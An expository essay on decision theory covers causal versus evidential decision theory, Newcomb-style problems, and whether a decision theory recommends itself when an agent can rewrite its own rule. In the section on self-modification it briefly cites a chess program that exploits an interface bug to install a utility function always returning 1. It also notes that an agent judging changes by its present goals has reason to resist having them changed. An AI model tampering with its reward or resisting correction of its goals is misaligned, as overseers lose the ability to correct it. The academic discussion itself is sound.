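# Replacing one's decision theory with a better one: how an agent can judge, prove and make the switch

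## Background: decision theories and the choice between them

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed many such rules, and they disagree about which one a rational agent should follow. The disagreement matters in practice to any agent that can change how it makes decisions. A person can resolve to treat risks differently, and a computer program with access to its own code can replace the part that selects its actions. Either of them has to use its current rule to decide whether to make the change.

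### What a decision theory takes in and gives out

In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) treats a decision theory as a function that takes a decision problem and some of the agent's attitudes, and returns the set of options the agent may rationally pick. This set can contain more than one option because options can tie. A decision problem consists of a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual, and a set of options. Each option has a utility in each state, a number that measures how much the agent values being in that state having picked that option. The attitudes usually include credences (degrees of confidence in the various states) and, for some theories, an attitude to risk.

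Pettigrew's running example is a patient who has one of two illnesses. The patient is 40% confident of having Illness 1 and 60% confident of having Illness 2, and has a current utility of 3. Medicine 1 almost cures Illness 1 and does nothing for Illness 2. Medicine 2 cures Illness 2 but makes Illness 1 worse.

| | Illness 1 (40%) | Illness 2 (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

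The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities across states, weighted by the probability of each state. For Medicine 1 that is (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4, and for Medicine 2 it is (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6. Expected utility theory permits only an option with the highest expected utility, so the patient should take Medicine 2.

Other theories give different answers. Maximin, a rule from the 1940s, permits only the options with the best worst-case outcome. The worst outcome is 3 for Medicine 1 and 0 for Medicine 2, so a patient who follows Maximin takes Medicine 1, even with the same beliefs and preferences as before.

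### Causal and evidential decision theory

In the medical case, the choice of drug has no bearing on which illness the patient has. Many decisions are not like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that if he is going to pass the exam, studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, studying is also wasted effort, so he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore the fact that studying makes passing more likely. To avoid it, the probabilities have to vary with the act, and the expected utility of an act A becomes

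EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S),

where the sum runs over the states S. The two best-known decision theories differ over how to read "P(S if A)".

To calculate the expected utility of an act A, evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the conditional probability of each possibility S given A, which is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A. An act therefore gets credit for everything it is evidence for, whether or not it causes it. Causal decision theory (CDT) instead uses a causal probability, which counts only what the act would cause. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, so the conditional probability goes up. But the first toss has no influence on the second, so the causal probability stays the same. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives a single formula for expected utility that yields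 EDT or CDT depending on which of these probabilities is used.

There are several ways to make the causal reading precise. In David Lewis's 1981 version, the agent considers every hypothesis K about how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does now. The expected utility of an act A is Σ P(K) × U(K and A). The weights P(K) are the same for every act, so the evidence an act provides about K doesn't affect the act's expected utility.

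The two theories usually agree, because most acts are evidence only for what they cause. The standard case in which they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the closed box only if it forecast one-boxing. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this, and the predictor has already left.

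| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is measured in dollars, EDT values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, because the closed box is full with probability 0.99 conditional on one-boxing. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) Conditional on two-boxing, that probability is only 0.01, so EDT values two-boxing at (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes only the closed box.

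An agent using CDT treats the contents of the closed box as already settled. Let p be the agent's credence that the box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes.

The conflict arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With these prizes, the evidential calculation favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, while the causal calculation favors two-boxing at any accuracy.

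One-boxers point out that they generally leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that being rewarded does not make them rational. They also cite the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent refrains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A causal agent smokes, because abstaining cannot remove a lesion, and here CDT's answer looks like the sensible one. Some versions of EDT permit smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that these versions also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The argument has gone on for decades, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling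 perspective on decision theory*, still finds no consensus on which theory captures rational behavior.

### What changes when an agent changes its theory

Changing a decision rule is different from changing goals. In Newcomb's problem, the causal and the evidential agent want money equally and disagree only about how to evaluate the acts that might get it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a separate formal model for each kind of change. In the first, every action includes a choice of the policy the agent will use at the next step, while its utility function stays the same. A policy is a full plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In the second, the action selects the agent's next utility function, and behavior changes because the later agent serves a new goal. The paper's example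 of the second kind is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to install a utility function that always returns 1, which gives it a perfect score and leaves it no reason to play chess.

A change of decision rule and a change of goals can look identical from the outside because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that assigns value only to following that policy. After a change of rule, the agent can still judge the result by its original goals, whereas a change of goals replaces that standard and so gives the original agent a reason to resist. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent which assesses possible changes by its present utility function will not choose to modify that function.

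Meacham excludes changes of goals when he tests decision theories. He illustrates why with an agent who now values only the happiness of sentient beings but expects to value only money later. Judged by EDT with the agent's current values, a lifetime of promoting happiness is better than the life the agent will actually lead by following EDT. The later choices look bad because the agent's values will have changed, so the example is no criticism of EDT.

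An agent can also commit itself to a single act without changing its decision rule. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines people who can make irrevocable resolutions. Before the predictor makes its forecast, one of them resolves to take only the closed box. This resolution is rational under CDT as well as EDT, because making it that early causes the predictor to put the million in the box. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls such a commitment uncontroversially right, and adds that it turns the agent's future self into an automaton that no longer makes a decision. But the commitment does not change the agent's standards. Yudkowsky remarks that, once the contents of the box were fixed, causal agents bound in this way would still wish they could take both boxes.

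Rewriting the decision rule goes further than making a commitment. The future self still makes a decision, but by a different method, which also applies to problems that nobody had in mind at the time of the rewrite. The boundary between commitments and rewrites is not sharp. One rewrite that Yudkowsky considers, CDT with a single exception for Newcomb's problem, works much like a commitment. At the other end are policy-selecting theories, whose users pick the best policy from a fixed starting point and then follow it whatever they later observe.

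The word "theory" is also ambiguous. It can mean a criterion, the standard an act must meet to be rational, or a procedure, the method an agent runs to choose its acts. Meacham explicitly means the first. He takes decision theory to be about which acts one ought to perform, not how one ought to reason. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the formula for EDT can be read either way, as a constraint on how to value acts or as an algorithm that computes a number for each available act and executes the act with the highest number.

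A good criterion can make a poor procedure, because the full calculation may be more than any agent can carry out. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, still want a formal process for identifying the best decision, even though no machine could run it, because they think designers need to know what their practical shortcuts approximate. Following a procedure can also have side effects. Sjölander imagines a case in which following CDT makes people so introspective that their well-being suffers, even though the acts they choose are good for them.

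For this reason an agent could rewrite itself to run a new procedure while keeping its old view of what makes an act rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a position on Newcomb's problem, where a causal theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box. An agent that cultivated this disposition would be making a wise change that leads it to act irrationally by its original standard. One of the main disputes is whether this position is stable or an embarrassment for CDT.

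### The choice of a theory as a decision

Sjölander notes that EDT and CDT each maximize a quantity that ranks acts, which does not by itself rank theories. Pettigrew suggests that one might judge a decision theory by how well it serves one's ends, since it is an account of how to choose means to those ends. But a theory can do well on some problems and badly on others, so an agent comparing two theories has to weigh a gain in one situation against a loss in another. Decision theories are meant to tell agents how to do this weighing, so the agent already needs one to choose between them.

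Suppose the patient in the medical example knows that this one decision lies ahead and wants to settle in advance whether to make it by expected utility or by Maximin. Expected utility leads to Medicine 2, with utilities of 0 and 10 in the two states, and Maximin leads to Medicine 1, with utilities of 9 and 3. Choosing between the theories therefore amounts to choosing between the medicines again. Each theory comes out best by its own standard, expected utility by 6 to 5.4 and Maximin by 3 to 0. Using a third theory to decide between them only raises the question of why anyone should trust the third.

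Self-endorsement is not always so easy. An agent is usually unsure which problems it will face, and over a range of possible problems a rival may do better by a theory's own standard. In cases like Newcomb's, other parties also respond to the kind of agent they are dealing with, so adopting a theory early enough changes the rewards available. Pettigrew calls a theory self-recommending if it permits its own use when applied to the choice between decision theories.

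The philosopher Brian Skyrms raised the question in 1982, observing that choosing a method for a whole sequence of decision problems is itself a decision problem, to which sufficiently general theories apply. Meacham took this up in 2010, asking whether CDT and EDT recommend themselves and whether the answer changes for agents who can bind themselves to a plan. Pettigrew extended the test to many rivals of expected utility theory. In a first sketch, the blog post *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022), he wrote that someone had surely explored the idea before, but that he could not find where.

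In a 2010 paper, Yudkowsky considered the question for a different kind of agent, a program that can rewrite its own source code. Soares and Fallenstein, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advanced AI safety group, connected the two lines of work by citing both Skyrms and Meacham. They asked whether the designers of an intelligent machine could rely on it to find and fix the faults in its own decision theory.

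## Deciding what counts as a better theory

A proof that one decision theory is better than another must start from a definition of "better". The proof can show that a theory meets the definition, but not that the definition is the right one. Philosophers have mostly used three criteria: whether a theory gives the right verdicts on particular cases, whether it obeys general principles of rationality, and whether its users get good results. In the dispute between CDT and EDT, both sides have drawn arguments from each.

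### Verdicts on cases

The simplest test of a theory is to describe a problem, decide what a sensible agent would do, and check whether the theory agrees. The smoking lesion is an objection of this kind to EDT. Andy Egan devised a well-known counterpart for CDT, and *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) adds numbers to it. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Killing them has utility 10 for him, dying himself has utility −100, and not pressing has utility 0. He is 99% sure that he is not a psychopath, but he thinks pressing the button would be strong evidence that he is one, raising the probability to 0.9.

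This evidence doesn't affect the CDT calculation, because pressing the button would not turn Johnny into a psychopath. The expected value of pressing is (0.01 × −100) + (0.99 × 10) = 8.9, so according to CDT he should press. Some people find this reckless. Arntzenius says he has no strong intuitions about the case and can imagine a causal theorist still holding that Johnny should press.

The main weakness of judging decision theories by intuitions about cases is that it settles little when people's intuitions differ, as they do sharply in Newcomb's problem. The test is also too easy to pass. A one-boxer could get the desired verdict by adding an exception to CDT for Newcomb's problem, and could add further exceptions for any other case on a list. But an agent that wants a new decision rule needs one for problems that are not on the list.

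### General principles

An alternative is to judge the rules behind many choices. Expected utility theory rests on a handful of such rules, called axioms. One is transitivity, under which an agent that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. A more controversial one is independence, which is closely related to what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same outcome in some circumstances, those circumstances should not affect the choice between them.

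The economist Maurice Allais devised a test of this principle. In a common version, someone chooses between A and B, then between C and D, and then draws one of 100 lottery tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A, which makes them rich for certain, and then D. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D, so anyone who picks A and D violates the sure-thing principle. Savage himself violated it when Allais gave him problems of this type in 1952. He later reversed his preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error", but Allais didn't think the original preference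 was a mistake.

Their disagreement suggests an experiment. If people who break a rule change their choices once they understand it, they plausibly accept it as a standard, and if they don't change them, perhaps they don't accept it. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried this in 1974 with 29 subjects and imaginary stakes. Subjects who had violated the principle read an argument for it in Savage's style, and subjects who had obeyed it read an argument against it in Allais's style. Everyone then chose again, and 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have expected. In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky asked other subjects to rate the arguments before choosing. Their ratings tended to favor Allais, but their choices conformed to expected utility theory. It is hard to say which result shows what people think on reflection.

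*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a larger experiment with real money. The 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw six axioms as simple diagrams. For each axiom, they decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or make it themselves. To check that subjects were not just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Subjects accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

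The subjects then worked through 33 lottery problems, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to provoke violations. Accepting an axiom made little difference to behavior. The violation rate was 30% for axioms the subjects had accepted and 24% for the others. Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between an axiom they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both, or do neither.

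| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence alone | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposites of the axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards. That seems right for some of the axioms, but the evidence on independence is much weaker. In a follow-up with 500 people online, subjects changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 31% of violations, and changed them to fit its opposite in 31% of violations of that rule. Some of the revising may therefore show only a willingness to follow whatever rule they are shown. The revisers also weren't especially reflective. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their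 choices as to drop the axiom, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. Subjects revised their choices to fit the real axiom significantly more often than its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter requires that an option chosen from three still be chosen when one of the other two is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with a smaller effect. Bayle and colleagues found no such difference for the independence axiom, and they suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more complex axioms.

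They also cite a recent repetition of Slovic and Tversky's experiment in which violations persisted again. The 147 subjects chose for real money, and the share who violated the sure-thing principle was about 41% both before and after they read an argument. Many subjects changed their choices, however. Of the 60 who began by violating the principle, 32 switched to obeying it, and of the 87 who began by obeying it, 33 switched to violating it. The experimental design may affect such results. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) explains that Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced the axioms in abstract terms before anyone had made a choice, whereas the rival approach confronts participants directly.

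People's considered judgments support transitivity fairly well, but they do not settle whether expected utility theory is better than rivals that reject independence. Even if they did, they would not favor either CDT or EDT over the other, because both theories maximize expected utility and agree about ordinary lotteries.

Arntzenius proposes a principle that does separate them: a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. He tests it on a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box A contains $10 or nothing, Box B contains $1, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Mary, who follows EDT, values taking Box A alone at $9 and taking both at $2, so she types "A" into a computer. Before the computer carries out her instruction, she gets to see what is in the boxes. She knows before she types that she will then wish she had taken both, because that would get her $1 more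 whether Box A is empty or full. A causal agent avoids this regret because it values taking both boxes at $1 more from the start.

But the same principle also counts against CDT. Deciding to press the button gives Johnny strong evidence that he is a psychopath, so his credence that he is one rises to 0.9. The expected utility of pressing is then (0.9 × −100) + (0.1 × 10) = −89. (Arntzenius prints −80.) If he decides against pressing, his credence falls to zero and pressing looks attractive again. He therefore regrets either decision as soon as he makes it. Arntzenius concludes that both standard theories are unsatisfactory and proposes a modified form of CDT, in which the agent deliberates until its credences about its own act stop changing.

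### The "why ain'cha rich?" argument

Results seem to offer a more neutral test, since causal and evidential agents both want money, and money can be counted. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set out the reasoning behind this question in 2012. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing, and everyone can see this in advance, so CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

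Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, an argument that comes from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Lewis agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, arguing that there was no million for the two-boxers to take by the time they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational."

Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this reply. They would have to if a predictor could reward irrational choices whichever theory of rationality were true. To find out whether it could, he imagined that the predictor, which used to leave the million for people it expected to act irrationally by CDT's standard, announces that it will now leave the million for people it expects to act irrationally by EDT's standard.

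This is impossible. Let m₁ be the agent's credence that the million is there conditional on one-boxing, and m₂ the same credence conditional on two-boxing. Under EDT, one-boxing is irrational exactly when m₁ is less than m₂ + 0.001, where 0.001 is the extra thousand dollars as a fraction of the million.

- Suppose one-boxing is the irrational choice. Then the predictor rewards one-boxers, so m₁ is close to 1 and m₂ is close to 0. But that makes one-boxing rational.
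- Suppose two-boxing is the irrational choice. Then the predictor rewards two-boxers, so m₁ is close to 0 and m₂ is close to 1. But that makes two-boxing rational.
- Suppose the choices are tied. Then neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. But in that case two-boxing is better by $1,000, so there is no tie.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), expecting a large enough reward for an act makes it rational. A predictor can therefore reward acts that are irrational by EDT's standard only by surprise, and Newcomb's problem involves no surprise. Lewis regretfully called the result a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently say that their wealth proves a great deal and two-boxers can consistently deny that it proves anything. In *Richness and rationality*, the philosopher Adam Bales also concludes that the argument from wealth leads to deadlock.

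In other words, the causal reply is that the contest is unfair. *Riches and Rationality*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, is a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe protests that Erica had more money in front of her. On this view, a fair contest would give both women the same boxes, and Chloe would then always leave with $1,000 more. By the end, Chloe holds that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth it creates over the long run, not the wealth it has.

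### Cases in which evidential agents do worse

Lewis's proof depends on the agent not knowing, when it chooses, whether the million is there. If the agent finds out first, a predictor can also reward choices that are irrational by EDT's standard. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts the million in the first box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone even after seeing the money. An agent that sees a full box can take $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and by both CDT and EDT it should take the larger sum. The predictor foresees this, so agents that follow either theory find the first box empty and leave with $1,000. Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, notes that agents that follow functional decision theory, a newer rival to both, generally find the million and take only that box.

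Arntzenius thinks anyone who leaves the extra money behind in this situation is insane, and says their wealth hardly shows that they are more rational. Many evidential theorists would agree, but they would then be giving the same reply that Gibbard and Harper gave about the original problem.

In his other example, causal agents end up with more money. Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose her next bet.

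| Announcement | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | +$1 | +$2 |
| "You will lose" | −$2 | −$1 |

Whatever Mary hears, the Red Sox bet looks better by $1, so as an evidential agent she always bets on the Red Sox, who usually lose. In ten typical games she wins $2 once and loses $1 nine times, for a net loss of $7.

A causal agent considers the possible outcomes of the game, which do not depend on its bet. It values the Yankees bet at (0.9 × $1) − (0.1 × $2) = $0.70 and the Red Sox bet at −$0.70. It always bets on the Yankees and ends up $7 ahead after ten games. Arntzenius has to assume that this agent has no opinion about how it will bet. If it knew it would bet on the Yankees, it could infer from the announcement "you will lose" that the Red Sox were about to win.

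An evidential theorist can defend Mary with an argument much like Chloe's. Mary hears "you will lose" before nine games out of ten, while a causal agent hears it before only one. Among people who hear the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox always do better. So Mary made the best of worse opportunities. Anyone who rejects this defense should be suspicious of the same defense when causal agents use it in Newcomb's problem, and vice versa.

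The philosopher Ian Wells tried to resolve this impasse in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019). He accepts the causal reply to the original argument, because one-boxers and two-boxers did not have equal opportunities. He then constructs a new problem in which, he argues, the opportunities are equal and evidential agents still end up poorer. If he is right, the results count against EDT. But his argument depends on a notion of opportunity that an evidential theorist may not share.

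### Restricting the contest to fair problems

No decision theory can get the best results in every possible problem. For any theory, someone could inspect each agent's decision rule, fine the users of that theory a million dollars and pay everyone else. The theory's users would then do worse than everyone else, however good their choices were. The blog post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a similar example, in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a minimal level. People in that situation are better off being irrational, but few people would conclude that irrationality is better.

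One response is to exclude such problems as unfair. Yudkowsky imagines a being that rewards people for listing their options in English and choosing the last in alphabetical order, and gives nothing to anyone who makes the same choice for a different reason. He contrasts this with Newcomb's predictor, which pays all one-boxers the same amount however they reach their decision. In *Timeless Decision Theory* he therefore compares theories only on what he calls decision-determined problems, in which an agent's payoff depends only on the decisions it makes or would make, not on how it reaches them.

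This rules out the demon and the million-dollar fine. It keeps both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the transparent boxes depend only on what the agent would do if it saw the money. It also keeps the baseball bets, because the predictor's announcements depend only on the games and on how Mary will bet. If a theory loses in any of these problems, its loss can't be explained by a penalty on how its users think.

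Daniel Hintze's *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014) compares decision theories by the problems on which they perform well. In his sense, one decision procedure dominates another if it performs well on every problem where the other does and also on some where the other does badly. Performing well means having a higher expected utility before entering the problem. Hintze argues that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory dominates both CDT and EDT, and that updateless decision theory, which selects policies, dominates timeless decision theory.

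Policy-selecting theories do so well here for a simple reason. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff an agent can expect beforehand depends only on its policy, so the problem amounts to a function from policies to expected payoffs. An agent that knows this function and picks a policy with the highest expected payoff cannot do worse, by this measure, than an agent following any other theory. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the choice of problems and the decision to measure success in advance.

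William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), and Schwarz, in an earlier review, question whether functional decision theory gets its followers the most utility. The answer depends on which agents one compares. Two-boxers get more among agents who face a full box, and also among agents who face an empty one. Caspar Oesterheld argues more generally in *The Lack of Performance Metrics for CDT Versus EDT, etc.* (2018) that there is no neutral measure of performance on which the two sides agree. A causal theorist could also propose a different class of fair problems, in which predictions of an agent's choice never affect its payoff. That class would exclude Newcomb's problem, so the problem would not count against CDT.

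### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Scoring the same two agents in several ways makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose they face either Arntzenius's small Newcomb problem, with $10 and $1 at stake, or ten of his baseball bets.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Newcomb's problem | Ten baseball bets |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of the boxes and the results of the games | Causal agent ahead by $1 | Causal agent ahead by $14 |
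| What the agent knows when it chooses | Evidential agent ahead by $7 | Evidential agent ahead by $10 |
| Only the rules of the problem, before any prediction | Evidential agent ahead by $7 | Causal agent ahead by $14 |

On the first line, CDT wins both contests. On the second, EDT wins both, and the $10 is the extra dollar that a Red Sox bet brings after each announcement. Each theory looks best when the comparison holds fixed what the theory holds fixed, so neither result should persuade the other theory's supporters.

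The third line lets the predictions vary with the agent, as Hintze's measure does. Which theory has the higher average then depends on how often each problem comes up. If the agent faces Newcomb's problem with probability p and the ten bets otherwise, EDT does better when 7p > 14(1 − p), or p > 2/3. A policy-selecting agent, which would take one box and bet on the Yankees, would match the better of the two theories in each problem.

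One answer to the critics is that the third line is the natural choice for an agent deciding how to rewrite itself. If no predictor has examined the agent yet, there are no predictions or box contents to hold fixed, and even a causal theorist can agree that the agent's choice of rule will help to cause them. But this does not show that two-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place, which is what Lewis and MacAskill care about. The answer also fails if a predictor examined the agent before the rewrite, because the two sides then disagree again about whether to treat the prediction as settled.

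The agent also needs a source for the probabilities. An agent that expects to meet many accurate predictors has a reason to prefer one rule, while an agent that expects only ordinary lotteries may have no reason to switch. In Pettigrew's test, the agent weighs these prospects using the theory under examination.

Nobody can therefore prove that "EDT is superior to CDT" until the claim specifies which problems an agent might face, how likely each is, and what stays the same when one agent is compared with another. For example, EDT earns more on average than CDT for an agent that will face either the small Newcomb problem or the ten bets, gives the Newcomb problem a probability above two-thirds, and makes the comparison before any predictor has examined the agent.

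## Asking a theory to judge itself

Skyrms used "world" for the sequence of decision problems an agent will face, and "world decision problem" for the choice of one theory for all of them. In a passage that Meacham quotes, Skyrms noted that a rule might recommend itself in some worlds and a conflicting rule in others.

Pettigrew turned this idea into a formal test that evaluates each theory by its own standards. He conceded in *Self-recommending decision theories* that expected utility theory is bound to win if every theory is instead scored by its average result over all possible problems. That method might seem more neutral, but an average with equal weights is an expected utility with equal probabilities.

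### How the test works

In Pettigrew's test, the options are decision theories. Each state specifies which decision problem the agent will face, what the world is like, and which option the agent will pick if its theory permits more than one. The utility of a theory in a state is the utility of the option it leads the agent to pick there. For example, in a state where the agent faces the earlier choice between medicines and has Illness 1, maximin leads it to pick Medicine 1 and so has a utility of 9. Expected utility theory leads it to pick Medicine 2 and so has a utility of 0.

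Pettigrew assumes that these three matters are independent, so the agent learns nothing about what the world is like from learning which problem it faces. The agent then applies the theory under test to the choice between theories. The theory passes if it is among the options it permits.

### Why expected utility theory passes

Expected utility theory always passes in the form that Savage gave it, which assumes that the agent's choice has no bearing on how likely the states are. Let p(s) be the agent's credence in state s, μ(D) its credence that it will face problem D, and T(D) the option that theory T picks in D. The expected utility of using T is

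V(T) = Σ μ(D) × [Σ p(s) × U(T(D) in s)],

where the outer sum runs over problems and the inner sum over states. The proof has four steps.

1. For any problem D, the part in brackets is the expected utility of the option that T picks in D.
2. Expected utility theory picks an option with the highest expected utility in D, so its bracket is at least as large as T's. If several options tie for the highest, it makes no difference which one the agent picks.
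3. Multiplying both brackets by μ(D) preserves the inequality, because μ(D) is never negative and is the same for both theories.
4. Adding up the results for all problems shows that V(expected utility theory) is at least as large as V(T).

The result holds whatever the agent's credences are. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) adds that a rival does strictly worse if it has any chance of picking an option without the highest expected utility. The paper also shows that the problem and the state of the world need not be independent, as long as the agent updates its credences when it learns which problem it faces.

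The theorem does not determine which credences an agent should have. Pettigrew's (2025) lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view* gives the example of Verity, who is one-third confident that the tennis player Jasmine Paolini will win a match. If Verity maximizes expected utility and doesn't know what price she will have to pay for a bet on Paolini, she will delegate the decision only to another expected utility maximizer who is one-third confident. But if she were two-thirds confident, she would delegate only to one who was two-thirds confident.

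### A theory that fails

The best-known theory to fail the test is risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed to allow for preferences like Allais's. Expected utility can be calculated by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each further improvement in utility, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak's theory uses the same calculation but first applies a risk function R to each probability, where R rises continuously from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, the theory is just expected utility theory. If R(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement has a weight of only 25%, which makes the agent cautious. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends the rationality of such agents against earlier objections by Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs.

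The following simple example, which is not Pettigrew's, shows the failure. An agent with R(p) = p² will face problem A or problem B with equal probability. In A, it can take 1 for sure or toss a fair coin for 3 or 0. In B, it gets 3 whatever it does.

If the agent knows it faces A, it values the sure option at 1 and the coin at 0 + R(0.5) × 3 = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so it takes the sure option. An expected utility maximizer would take the coin, which has an expected utility of 1.5.

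Now suppose the agent doesn't yet know which problem it will face and uses its risk-weighted theory to compare the two rules.

| Rule | Possible results | Risk-weighted value beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rule (take the sure 1 in A) | 1 (50%) or 3 (50%) | 1 + R(0.5) × 2 = 1.5 |
| Expected utility theory (take the coin in A) | 0 (25%) or 3 (75%) | 0 + R(0.75) × 3 = 1.6875 |

By its own standard, the agent should use expected utility theory, because the coin looks less dangerous when the agent might not have to toss it. In A alone, taking the coin lowers the chance of getting at least 1 from 100% to 50%. Judged beforehand, taking the coin lowers that chance only to 75%, and it raises the chance of getting 3 from 50% to 75%.

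The result depends on problem B. If the payoff in B were 0 instead of 3, the agent's own risk-weighted theory would be worth R(0.5) × 1 = 0.25 and expected utility theory would be worth R(0.25) × 3 = 0.1875, so the risk-weighted theory would pass.

Pettigrew and colleagues use the same kind of construction against any theory that permits Allais's preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and D to C in the lottery table given earlier. It thinks there is an 11% chance that it will get to invest in a company, which has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust. If it gets this choice, the safe option pays 1 million either way, while the risky one pays 5 million if the company survives and nothing if it goes bust.

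Suppose first that the agent would choose the risky option, and that it will receive 1 million if the choice never comes up. Planning to take the risky option gives a 1% chance of nothing, a 10% chance of 5 million and an 89% chance of 1 million, which is Allais's option B. Planning to play safe gives 1 million for certain, which is option A. The agent prefers A, so it would rather plan to play safe, even though it would take the risky option if the choice came up.

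Now suppose the agent would choose the safe option, and will receive nothing if the choice never comes up. The two plans then match C and D, and the agent prefers the risky plan. Either way, its theory undermines itself. If the agent is indifferent between the two investments, adding a tiny bonus to one of them produces the same conflict. Pettigrew and colleagues show that any violation of the independence axiom leads to a case like this.

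### How often risk-weighted theory fails

An agent might reply that it doesn't expect to face such a contrived pair of problems. Pettigrew objects in a similar way to a more familiar argument, often made by critics of Maximin, that the theory can lead to a certain loss over two decisions. In the first, the agent chooses between 1 for sure and a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and 0 otherwise. In the second, it chooses between 1 for sure and a gamble that pays 3 if it does not rain and 0 otherwise. An agent using Maximin takes the sure 1 both times, for a total of 2, while the two gambles together pay 3 whatever the weather. Pettigrew's objection is that a theory might make up for one bad sequence by doing well elsewhere.

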